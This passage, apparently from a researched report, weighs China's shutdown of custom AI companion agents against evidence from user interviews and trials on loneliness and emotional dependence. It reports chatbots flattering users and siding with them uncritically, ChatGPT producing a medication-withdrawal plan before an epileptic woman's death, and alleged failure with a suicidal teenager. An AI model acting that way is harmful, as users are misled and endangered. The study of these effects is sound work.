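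Users' preferences are part of the problem. A product manager for a Chinese AI therapy app told 凤凰网 that the team had worked hard to make it ask questions, as a counsellor would, but that the most common feedback was to stop asking and give a definite answer. A company whose chatbot challenges users more may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't make this change, which is a good argument for imposing the same rules on all companies.

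The concern that companies have a financial interest in users' attachment is a weaker argument for the shutdown. Doubao's custom agents were part of a largely free app, and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, described companion agents as high in risk and low in return for the platforms. ByteDance then directed users to Maoxiang, where advanced features cost money, according to The Star. Some users may therefore have moved to an app where the company has more financial interest in their attachment.

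### An ex-boyfriend's copy and a patient who left his doctors

A Doubao user surnamed Chen built an agent in November 2025 to imitate an ex-boyfriend she could no longer talk to. She gave it his background, personality and verbal habits, and uploaded recordings of his voice. She and the agent had exchanged more than 35,000 messages by the time of the shutdown. She told Sixth Tone that it had let her say things she had bottled up, but that the chatting became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past.

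The copy also changed. It was more attentive than the man had been and always available, and she began to value it above her real memories of him. This closely fits the argument for limits, because she had come to prefer an agreeable substitute to the actual relationship. However, losing the agent didn't end her attachment. She moved her data to Maoxiang, paid for another copy on a different platform, and said she would be very willing to pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

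The same kind of companion seems to have helped Zhao Ning, who appears in 北京青年报's *虚拟恋人是慰藉还是陷阱* (2026). She also couldn't get over a breakup and gave an AI partner her ex-boyfriend's name. She said that its reassurance restored her self-respect and made her feel that she could be loved. The two women's accounts suggest that whether a copy of an ex does harm depends partly on what the user does with it, though they can't show which outcome is more common.

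Doctors diagnosed Wei Bo (a pseudonym), now in his twenties, with depression when he was in high school. The senior specialist he saw dismissed his troubles as a symptom of being too young. He turned to ChatGPT, and at his lowest points talked to it for up to 12 hours a day. He has now stopped seeing doctors and feels he no longer needs his prescribed medication.

A clinician would have good reason to worry about this, because depression can return and a chatbot that accepts a patient's own view of his recovery won't question it. Wei told Sixth Tone, however, that his experience had been largely positive. He works as a photographer, has adopted a dog and says that his life is slowly moving forward. Li Yuting, a part-time therapist in Wuhan, told the same reporters that if someone functions well and feels their problems are resolved, "you cannot make their choices for them". It is impossible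 to judge from an interview whether Wei has recovered or is between episodes.

Replacing doctors with AI is still risky. 凤凰网 reports that a woman in Seattle died from epilepsy in February. Her father found that ChatGPT had drawn up a plan, which she followed, to cut her medication from 400 milligrams to nothing within weeks. Her case concerns bad medical advice, which a ban on AI boyfriends would not have prevented.

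### Whether the loneliness comes first

The main reply to this argument is that loneliness may cause dependence, rather than the reverse. People with few friends have more reason to seek a companion and to keep using it. If so, heavy users would be lonelier than other people even if companions had no effect on loneliness.

Much of the evidence for this reply comes from people who favour limits. Frances and Noorily call loneliness "the quiet engine" behind the popularity of companions. At the September forum, Aafjes-van Doorn cited surveys in which the people most inclined to use AI therapy tended to have severe symptoms, insecure attachments and little support in real life. Wei Bo was already depressed and far from his friends during some of his most difficult conversations with AI. A Doubao user in Hebei surnamed Wang told Sixth Tone that she was not very sociable and had few friends at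 school, and that her agent had filled a gap.

In *AI陪伴代替不了家人的拥抱*, 张 (2026), a journalist at 科技日报, rejects the claim that AI fills an emotional gap, at least for children. 张 argues that this claim reverses cause and effect, because a companion that never tires of a child removes the friction through which children mature. This suggests that companions could create a gap, but it doesn't show that there was no gap before children started using them.

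Loneliness and dependence can feed each other. Someone hurt by others might turn to an AI companion for comfort and then find it harder to go back to people. The relief mechanism would produce this pattern most strongly in anxious people, who have the most to avoid. 北京青年报 describes a 2026 study of Chinese users in which those who reviewed and organised their conversations turned AI into a tool for self-exploration, while those who used it to dwell on negative feelings felt worse the more they used it. The second group may also have been brooding before they turned to AI.

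The reply does little to weaken the case for better design. If lonely people are the most likely to become attached, companies have even more reason not to make them feel guilty for saying goodbye. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the same argument to justify removing companions, because people who were lonely before they had a companion will probably still be lonely without it.

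## The case that removal leaves lonely people worse off

Amy Sutton's case against bans starts from the loneliness people feel before they find an AI companion. TechRadar's July headline had made her seem to support China's restrictions. When the site consulted her again in August, she called AI companions a symptom of "rampant individualism", which she believes has destroyed the communities where people used to meet.

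### Sutton's argument against bans

People once learned to form relationships in places like pubs, parks, community centres and youth clubs. In the UK, where Sutton practises, many of these have lost funding or closed, and nothing has replaced them. She also points to the pandemic, social media, remote working and a lack of investment in mental health services, and is not surprised that people turn to technology. If she is right, removing AI companions does not address the reasons people use them.

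She also told TechRadar that being heard and accepted without judgement, "even by a machine, can be truly meaningful", especially for people who have been repeatedly let down by relationships or who can't get suitable help from services.

Losing an AI companion can leave a lonely person worse off even if the AI understands nothing. Tang Yicheng, a member of the Chinese Psychological Society's science popularisation committee, has compared confiding in AI to expressive writing. Putting a vague worry into words already helps a person sort out their feelings, and the AI also replies. Peng Kaiping, a psychologist at Tsinghua University, says in Beijing Youth Daily that users' capacity for empathy creates the sense of a shared feeling, and he compares the AI to a mirror. But if the benefit comes mostly from the user's own effort, a diary might provide much of it.

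Some users had nobody else to tell. 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes Cheng Lu, who began talking to an agent based on a television character in March 2025, when her family life, studies and friendships were all going badly. The people she confided in thought she was being melodramatic. In 经济观察报's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026), a student about to start her last year of high school had talked to her own AI character for more than 200 days. Other pupils had bullied her, and the character gave her comfort she couldn't find elsewhere. 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) describes Li Hui, whose family avoids talking about her dead father. She used an AI copy of him to tell him that she had married, had a child and bought a home.

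Sutton's most hopeful claim is that people can practise being vulnerable with an AI companion before risking it with someone who might reject them. This resembles the American Psychological Association's example of a socially anxious patient rehearsing introductions, and it only works if the user eventually talks to people. Sutton concedes that most current tools don't help users take that step, so her claim supports building better companions more than keeping the existing ones.

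However, her case against removal doesn't depend on practice. A companion that never helps lonely people make friends could still make a bad evening easier, and a ban would take away that relief without addressing the cause of their loneliness. Supporters of removal would have to show either that the relief does harm or that something better will replace it. Sutton wants any regulation to take account of the conditions that created the demand for companions.

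Phoebe Zhang, a South China Morning Post journalist, reached a similar conclusion in her column. She had experimented with AI relationships over the previous year and enjoyed the role-play. Zhang argued that policymakers were addressing the misuse of AI only superficially. She described two grieving users, one whom people had called melodramatic and one whose AI remembered her favourite food. Both closely match women in 中国新闻周刊's article from six days earlier and are probably the same people, so the column adds an opinion but few new cases.

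### Li Yuting and the client's right to choose

Li Yuting (a pseudonym), the Wuhan therapist who would leave the choice to clients who function well, also says therapists should not rush to judge people who turn to AI. She has practised part-time for two years and works full-time managing algorithm products at a technology company.

Most of this therapist's clients have discussed their feelings with AI before they arrive, and she told Sixth Tone that sessions always feel as if there are three people in the room. She has to separate the client's thoughts from the AI's output before she can work out what the client originally felt. She wants users to understand roughly how the technology works and where it falls short, including in emergencies.

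Li was talking about AI counselling and did not comment on the shutdown, but her principle still applies to it. Sutton argues that removal will leave people worse off, whereas Li's view implies that a competent adult who is coping well doesn't have to prove that a companion is good for them. On that view, taking away such a person's companion would be wrong even if the average user were slightly better off without one.

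It is hard to tell who is functioning well. Someone may feel that their problems are resolved because a chatbot keeps telling them so, which is what Chen Kehan fears. Li's job may make her more sympathetic to AI than most therapists are, although it also gives her a better idea of how AI produces its answers.

Clinicians who have publicly criticised the removal itself are hard to find. Chen Yu told Sixth Tone that she would rather see better regulation of platforms than outright bans, but she is a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship with quantitative methods. The psychologist Olive Woo, co-author of a book on DeepSeek and young people's mental health in China, called such tools "a glimmer of hope" but warned against relying on them too much. She said this in April, before the companies announced any closures.

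### The shortage of care in China

The closed pubs and youth clubs Sutton cites are in Britain, and she offers no evidence about community life in China. Her claim that services leave a gap is easier to test there.

Estimates of how many people need care vary with what they count. Sixth Tone cites the China Mental Health Survey, without giving its year, as finding that 6.8 per cent of adults have a depressive disorder at some point in their lives. An AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026) gives lower figures, 2.1 per cent for depression and 4.98 per cent for anxiety disorders, which it attributes to a 2019 government health programme. The lower depression figure presumably counts people who are ill at a given time, which would still be tens of millions in a country of 1.4 billion.

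The same digest, citing the World Health Organization's 2020 atlas, gives China 8.6 mental health professionals per 100,000 people, against about 112 in Japan and 224 in Germany. In one place it describes the 8.6 as psychotherapists only, which is probably a mistake. With 8.6 professionals per 100,000 people, a depression rate of 2.1 per cent implies roughly 240 people with depression for every professional, not counting people with other conditions.

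Psychiatrists are even scarcer, at about two per 100,000 people in China compared with roughly 17 in the European Union, according to a report from the news agency dpa that The Star published in April 2026 as *Why Chinese youth are turning to AI amid growing mental health crisis*. More than a million people in China hold counselling certificates, but Sixth Tone reports that only a small fraction practise actively over the long term. Yuan and Chen's *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Using Conversational Agents in Depression Diagnosis* also describes supply and demand as seriously out of balance, although it lists patients' dependence among the risks of using chatbots to fill the gap.

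Cost keeps people away too. Caixin reported in May 2026 that an hour of therapy cost hundreds or even thousands of yuan, while AI services were free or cost tens of yuan a month. Stigma is another barrier. Woo and her co-author, the AI expert Yuk Ming Tang, say that Chinese families often treat mental illness as a personal or family failure, and that fear of losing face can stop young people from seeing a professional. The Star gives no figure for how many it stops. There also seems to be no published national figure for how long people wait for therapy.

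People who do reach a counsellor may not find the session useful. A 28-year-old woman whom 凤凰网 calls Xiaoshui finished work at six, commuted for two hours and rushed to wash before a video appointment. She wanted to know why she couldn't stop scrolling through her phone after eleven at night, even when she was tired. As she remembers it, the counsellor said little more than that young people are like that these days. A second attempt on another platform cost 800 yuan (about 120 US dollars) and went no better, and she never tried again.

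ChatGPT told Xiaoshui that she was taking "compensatory freedom", because she was overworked and the late evening was the only time she had to herself. She found this convincing, and now talks to ChatGPT most nights for an hour or more. She compares it to a priest hearing confession. Liu Qi, a counsellor with four years' experience, told 凤凰网 that professionals generally avoid giving clients such labels and would want to know why the client was asking for one. Their approach may be better practice, but Xiaoshui had already paid for human help twice and got nothing she could use.

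These figures are fairly strong evidence for Sutton's claim about services. They are weaker evidence about loneliness, which is not an illness. More psychiatrists would not necessarily relieve it. Cheng Lu needed someone who would take her troubles seriously, and a friend could have done that. In a survey of about 3,000 people aged 18 to 35, which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and China Youth Daily published in January 2026, 16.5 per cent regarded AI as an intimate other they could turn to for comfort. The government plans to have a national system of psychological services and crisis intervention by 2030. That might help people with depression, but it will not necessarily give people who are lonely but not depressed anyone to talk to.

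### What the plain assistants can replace

A defender of the shutdown could reply that lonely users still have Doubao and Qwen, which answer at any hour and are free for ordinary conversation. Xiaoshui talks nightly with a general assistant, which suggests people can get a good deal of comfort without a custom agent.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the persona matters. They built an AI counsellor on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it on 202 people in a two-week randomised trial. People who used it had less depression, anxiety and loneliness in the short term than the control group. The humanlike version was clearly better at relieving loneliness, while the version without humanlike features was better at reducing stress.

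If the same is true of companions, the companies removed the feature that helped most with loneliness and kept a product better suited to stress. This is the best reason to think a plain assistant can't fully replace a custom agent, but the evidence is indirect. The trial's participants used a counselling tool for two weeks, whereas many Doubao users had spent a year or more with a character they had made themselves. The trial also measured the effects of gaining an AI counsellor, and losing a companion may not have the opposite effects.

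### A night-time psychologist and a depression diary

Wang, the Hebei student with few friends at school, says she overthinks. She told Sixth Tone that late at night her Doubao agent "acted as my psychologist and gave me guidance". It also entertained her and gave her a sense of personal connection. Since the shutdown, she said, her life has gradually become boring, and she misses the agent.

Wang's case fits Sutton's argument well. A student worrying in the middle of the night can't easily ring a counsellor, and Wang had few friends to message. She was bored and missed her companion, but Sixth Tone does not report that her mental health got worse. She could still ask the ordinary Doubao for guidance at night, though she seems to have lost the feeling that it came from someone who knew her.

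Xiao Yun, the Beijing woman whose Doubao always took her side against her husband, had severe depression and moderate anxiety. She shared her depression diary with Doubao every day and asked it to analyse her behaviour. It called her "strong and amazing" for leaving the house when she felt so awful. She enjoyed the praise but found the textbook phrases in other replies unsatisfying. When she told Doubao she had professional training in counselling, its manner changed completely.

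In the summer of 2025, feeling low, she went alone to see the sunflowers in Beijing's Olympic Forest Park. Her mood lifted as she walked. When she reached the flowers, she messaged a friend she had refused to see earlier that day and told her to come quickly. In May 2026 her doctor reduced her medication. She now cooks and buys new clothes, and she still shares the diary with AI.

Xiao Yun's recovery is evidence against the strongest version of the case for limits, in which an agreeable chatbot steadily draws its user away from people. She used Doubao daily and got praise and one-sided advice from it, but she still wanted her friend there. Her recovery isn't evidence that Doubao made her better, because she was also taking medication and seeing a doctor, and depression often lifts with time. She also appears to have used the ordinary assistant, which the shutdown left in place, so her case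 is better evidence about using AI alongside treatment than about losing a companion.

### Whether relief keeps people from seeking help

Relief can be harmful if it lets someone put off treatment they need. A person who feels calmer after each conversation may never become desperate enough to see a doctor, while the underlying problem continues. 北京青年报 raises this objection and says comfort from a chat should not delay professional help when distress keeps returning or starts to affect daily life. Wei Bo, who stopped seeing doctors, may be an example.

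The danger is greatest in a crisis. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They alleged that he had repeatedly told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it had failed to stop him. 北京青年报 notes that the court has not yet ruled. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones, and someone who uses a chatbot as a psychologist every night is likely to have long conversations.

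The most direct Chinese evidence on seeking help comes from a small online survey in Liu's *An Empirical Study on Emotional Dependence and the Substitution Effect*. Liu recruited professionals in large cities such as Shanghai and Beijing through chains of personal contacts and received 138 responses, of which 84 were usable. Participants rated statements such as "I find it difficult to stop using the AI chatbot when I feel down" and whether they would consult a psychologist if they had serious emotional difficulties.

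Participants who were more dependent on chatbots were less willing to consult a professional. Willingness was 0.24 to 0.45 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of dependence, depending on the statistical model. This difference is noticeable, but far from showing that chatbots completely replace professionals. Liu found no sign that the link depended on shame about seeking help or previous experience of therapy, but a survey of 84 people could easily have missed such an effect.

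Liu's survey can't establish the conclusion that dependence reduces the intention to seek help, because it measured both at the same time. People who already distrust psychologists, or can't afford them, have more reason to rely on a chatbot. Xiaoshui would probably score high on dependence and low on willingness to seek help, and her bad experiences with counsellors help explain the low willingness. Liu also asked about chatbots in general, not companions specifically, and didn't ask whether people had actually sought help.

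Most of Li Yuting's clients talk to AI and still come to see her, which suggests the opposite. But like Chen Kehan, she only meets people who seek therapy. Individual cases don't settle the question either, since Xiao Yun kept seeing her doctor and Wei Bo stopped. Researchers would need to follow companion users over time and count their appointments to find out whether they seek human help more or less often.

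Companies can design chatbots to direct people to help. JD Health, a Chinese healthcare company, offers an AI companion for mild distress that refers moderate and severe cases to human professionals, according to Caixin's digest. From 15 July, the Measures would have required a custom agent in Doubao to encourage users in extreme distress to seek help. A student who now takes the same worries to the plain assistant may be using a service exempt from that duty.

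## Whether AI companions reduce or increase loneliness

Sutton argues against bans on the assumption that AI companions relieve loneliness, at least for an evening. Li Zhengxin, the communications professor who worries about companions that always agree, expects them to make people lonelier over time. Researchers have tested both ideas in experiments lasting 15 minutes to four weeks and in surveys spread over a year.

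Most of these studies measured loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire with statements such as "I feel left out". The versions differ in length and scoring, so researchers often express a change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Psychologists usually call a change of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium.

### Relief straight after a conversation

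The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Before and afterwards, they answered a three-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale, scored out of 100. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 (0.25 standard deviations) among the 54 people who talked to the AI, and from 38.4 to 31.3 (0.24 standard deviations) among the 46 who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

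The human partner was a stranger typing on the same website, so the result doesn't show that an AI companion is as good as a friend. The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, although the findings held with those people included.

Their next experiment lasted a week. Of the people who completed it, 314 talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion that remembered earlier conversations, and 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Across the week, the companion users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations. But loneliness also declined from day to day at a similar rate in the group without a chatbot, so the relief from each conversation did not visibly accumulate. The researchers suspect that the daily questions themselves made people feel cared for.

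A third experiment, with 1,381 people, is relevant to what Doubao and Qwen users lost. A friendly companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a general assistant by 2.1, while a basic bot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar did not reduce it. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, and this difference statistically accounted for much of its advantage, which agrees with Huang, Ding and colleagues' findings on humanlike AI counsellors. However, De Freitas and colleagues had instructed their assistant to be formal and impersonal. The ordinary Doubao, by contrast, praised Xiao Yun for leaving the house, so the gap between it and a custom agent may be smaller.

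Asking people about loneliness both before and after a chat might prompt them to report an improvement. To check this, the researchers asked another 713 people only afterwards. Those who had used the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those who had used the basic bot, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, so chatting with the companion does seem to relieve loneliness.

All the participants were paid members of online panels in the US, and few would have looked for an AI companion themselves. Harvard Business School helped fund the work, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest, but they took up the question after the head of Replika, a companion app, and her investors told them that the app made users less lonely. The researchers built their own chatbot for the experiments, so Replika had no direct control over the results.

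### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Supporters of limits can most easily cite a finding from a much longer trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness with an eight-question scale from 1 to 4, and the average at the start was 2.22.

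The assigned features made very little difference to loneliness. After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people in the voice groups finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed. People assigned personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics. These differences are roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the fall.

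People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, even after accounting for how lonely they were at the start. They also socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Daily use was about three times as strongly linked to dependence as to loneliness, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.03 on roughly similar scales.

This link is still a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Random assignment makes groups alike on average before an experiment begins, so a later difference between them must come from what the researchers assigned or from chance. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic and set a minimum time, but participants decided how much longer to talk. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night and finished the month lonelier,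 even if the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't remove this problem, because the breakup came later. To test the effect of time, researchers would need to assign people different amounts, such as five minutes or an hour.

Adjusting for time also makes the voice results harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed, so the voice itself changed how long they talked. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day may therefore have been a keener user than someone who spoke for ten minutes, and comparing them loses some of the protection of random assignment.

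"Heavy use" in the trial was also only heavy relative to other participants. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Yan Yongqi and Wei Bo used their chatbots far more than that, so the trial can't show what happens at their level of use.

Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. This is a reason for caution, although the finding about heavy use is unflattering to the company. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained ethics approval and registered their research questions in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient results later. Participants received $100 each, and more than 70 per cent had never used a companion chatbot, so they were not typical of people who seek one out.

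### A stranger, a word game and a colder chatbot

The results of these trials depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues studied 296 first-semester students who either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote a brief journal entry each day for two weeks (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*).

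Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person, and by about 2 per cent in both the chatbot and journal groups (404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Only the first fall was statistically significant. Sam did improve students' mood just after a conversation, as De Freitas and colleagues would predict, but Li told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard".

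*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, was less effective against loneliness than human partners, even though it showed more empathy than they did. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The researchers suspect that caring for someone else helps relieve loneliness, which a companion with no needs of its own can't really offer. A fellow student can also invite you to things, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end.

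Those pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have helped. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations, as a custom agent in Doubao could. The comparison with a person is also a little unfair to companions, because the researchers found each participant a willing stranger to text. Cheng Lu, whose confidants thought she was being melodramatic, had no such help. For someone in her position, the journal is the more useful comparison, and the chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

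Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, a commercial companion, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 American adults to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and analysed the 155 who finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness on the full 20-question UCLA scale, or on a separate scale of social health. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues found.

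After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than people who played word games, but the difference was gone by the third week. If Replika had dulled the desire for other people, its users should have reported a weaker wish, although the questions were about wanting someone to talk to and didn't specify a human.

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), compared warmer AI with colder AI. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from formal and distant to warm and eager for a relationship. They measured social health with a single score that combined an eight-question UCLA scale and a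 measure of social isolation.

Warmth made almost no difference to that score. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a harm of 0.02 to a benefit of 0.10. Warm versions did put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. Participants also found the warm versions less engaging over time, but felt sadder each week when their conversations ended.

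About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. Emotional dependence may therefore grow even when loneliness doesn't change, which helps explain why a therapist might worry about a client who is no lonelier than before. The trial gives less support to the American Psychological Association's advice to limit a chatbot's memory, because letting the model access past conversations mostly had no effect.

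The researchers, who worked mainly at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, chose participants to match the British population, so they weren't studying only enthusiasts. But everyone in the four-week trial talked to an AI, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people between that trial and a second one in which people talked to it once. The study therefore shows that a warmer AI didn't reduce loneliness more than a colder one, but it doesn't show how either would compare with no AI.

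Overall, the trials provide much stronger evidence of temporary relief than of lasting relief, although Huang, Ding and colleagues found less loneliness after two weeks with an AI counsellor than in a control group. The trials don't show that moderate use over a few weeks makes people lonelier.

### A year of surveys

Friendships may take longer than four weeks to fade. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, four months later. People who increased this use also tended to feel more isolated four months later.

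This is better evidence about the order of events than a single survey could give, and it fits the idea that loneliness and companion use each increase the other. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about the same size in both directions. He avoided calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could have increased both their loneliness and their interest in chatbots.

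The evidence for the second half of the loop is weaker. Chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation when the researchers measured it with a single question, but it didn't significantly predict lower social connection on a broader measure. On that broader measure, people who felt disconnected did later use chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures something more stable, which a chatbot would be slow to change. That may be right, but the analyses were exploratory, and one of the two results could be a fluke.

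*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. The researchers also counted asking for advice on life decisions as social use. Many participants may never have had anything like a custom agent.

### How a companion could help every evening and hurt over a month

An example with an imaginary person, Lin, and invented numbers shows how De Freitas and colleagues and Folk and Dunn could all be right. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, Lin scores 20 on evenings with friends and 50 on evenings alone. She sees friends three evenings a week and spends the other four alone, so her weekly average is 37.1.

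Lin then gets an AI companion and talks to it every evening she spends at home. Each conversation lowers her loneliness from 50 to 40 for an hour. An evening lasts four hours, so her average for an evening at home falls from 50 to 47.5. The table shows how her week changes.

| Lin's week (invented) | Evenings with friends | Evenings at home | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion | 3 | 4 | 37.1 |
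| Companion, same evenings with friends | 3 | 4 | 35.7 |
| Companion, two fewer evenings with friends | 1 | 6 | 43.6 |
| No companion, two fewer evenings with friends | 1 | 6 | 45.7 |

If Lin keeps seeing her friends, the companion makes her slightly less lonely. If it leads her to drop two evenings with them, her average loneliness rises by 6.5 points. A researcher who questioned her before and after each conversation would still record a ten-point fall in loneliness every time, while one who surveyed her at the beginning and end of the month would record more companion use and more loneliness. Sutton could accurately cite the first result, and Li Zhengxin the second.

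But suppose Lin got the companion because her friends moved away. She would again spend one evening with friends and six at home, and her loneliness would again average 43.6, so the monthly survey would look the same. In this case, though, the companion would be lowering her loneliness by about two points, because without it her average would be 45.7. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to know why she began seeing her friends less.

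With these numbers, Lin would lose the whole benefit of the companion by giving up slightly more than one evening with friends every three weeks. She might not notice such a small change. But the result depends heavily on the large invented gap between her good and bad evenings. Someone who finds their friends tiring, or has none, has less to lose.

### Whether companions really take time from people

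*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of substitution among American users of Character.AI. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers concluded that companions may lower well-being by replacing time with other people.

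The effect the researchers calculated through lost company was only about 0.02 standard deviations. They measured time with other people only at the second survey, together with that year's chatbot use and well-being, so the data would look the same whether Lin's friends had moved away or been neglected. Intensive use at the first survey didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers allowed for earlier well-being and later use. Only one of the six questions in their measure of well-being was about loneliness.

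Most of the participants who dropped out had left the website Zhang and colleagues used to recruit them. But those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically but could not rule out others. They also had no access to Character.AI's records of changes to its models, so they couldn't tell whether the product had changed during the year.

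In Guingrich and Graziano's more reassuring trial, ten minutes a day with Replika didn't measurably damage people's social health. An hour or more a day might, because it takes up more of the evening. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the whole population, which seems fair.

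AI can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. This supports Sutton's claim about practice, but the participants already had a particular person to talk to and a reason to do so. Using a companion to avoid talking to people, because avoiding them is a relief, might have the opposite effect.

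### Who benefits and who may be harmed

The trials provide the least evidence about severely lonely people, who matter most to this dispute. Petrova points out that few of the students in Li's trial were very lonely to begin with. Dunn says we don't yet know whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and that such people may be more vulnerable to further isolation. But she doesn't think it is a terrible idea for someone deprived of company to turn to a chatbot.

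Survey results are mixed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults that associated companion use with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among American users who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from companions. These findings may be compatible, since loneliness differs from social isolation. A lonely person with friends could use a companion on a bad night and still see those friends later, while an isolated person might have no one else to turn to. Neither survey can show that companions caused the difference in well-being, because people chose whether to use them.

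In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations with the chatbot were associated with a further drop in socialising among people who had socialised little at the start. People who tended to avoid their own emotions also finished lonelier, as did those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others. The last two results came from exploratory analyses of traits that the researchers couldn't assign. Therapists can use them as warning signs, but they don't prove that the same person would have been better off without a chatbot.

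People's own accounts of how a companion affects them may be unreliable. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who most wanted company on the first day tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better than anyone else on a separate scale of social health. Some may have noticed a benefit that the scale missed, or they may have thought well of Replika because it felt like a friend.

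The amount of use probably matters, but the evidence for a safe limit is poor. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who sent more messages during their 15 minutes felt slightly more relief. In the month-long trial, people who chose to spend more minutes a day were lonelier at the end. Long conversations might help if they are occasional but do harm if they happen every night. What people do with the time could matter too. In the Chinese study, users who dwelt on negative feelings felt worse the more they used AI. None of these studies tested the two-hour reminder that the Measures require, and two hours is several times the heaviest average daily use in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

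The effect may also depend on age, partly because older people often use different products. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, 30 of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved more in that group than in the 30 without one. In interviews, participants mentioned company, a sense of presence and the return of a daily routine. Restoring a routine may help for reasons that have little to do with conversation. The review also reports that a study of Hyodol, another companion robot, found no statistically significant reduction in loneliness.

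*Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a wider review, includes a study in which people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using an Amazon voice assistant. These results give some support to Article 6 of the Measures, which encourages companionship services for the elderly, but they are weak evidence about younger adults with AI boyfriends. Older people may not face lower risks, because in the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

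## What sudden loss does to attached users

Losing an AI companion overnight may harm a user even if the companion was bad for them. Trials of companion use can't show whether it does, because their participants had no long-standing companion to lose. The evidence comes from press interviews with Chinese users and from research, nearly all of it outside China, on earlier closures and updates.

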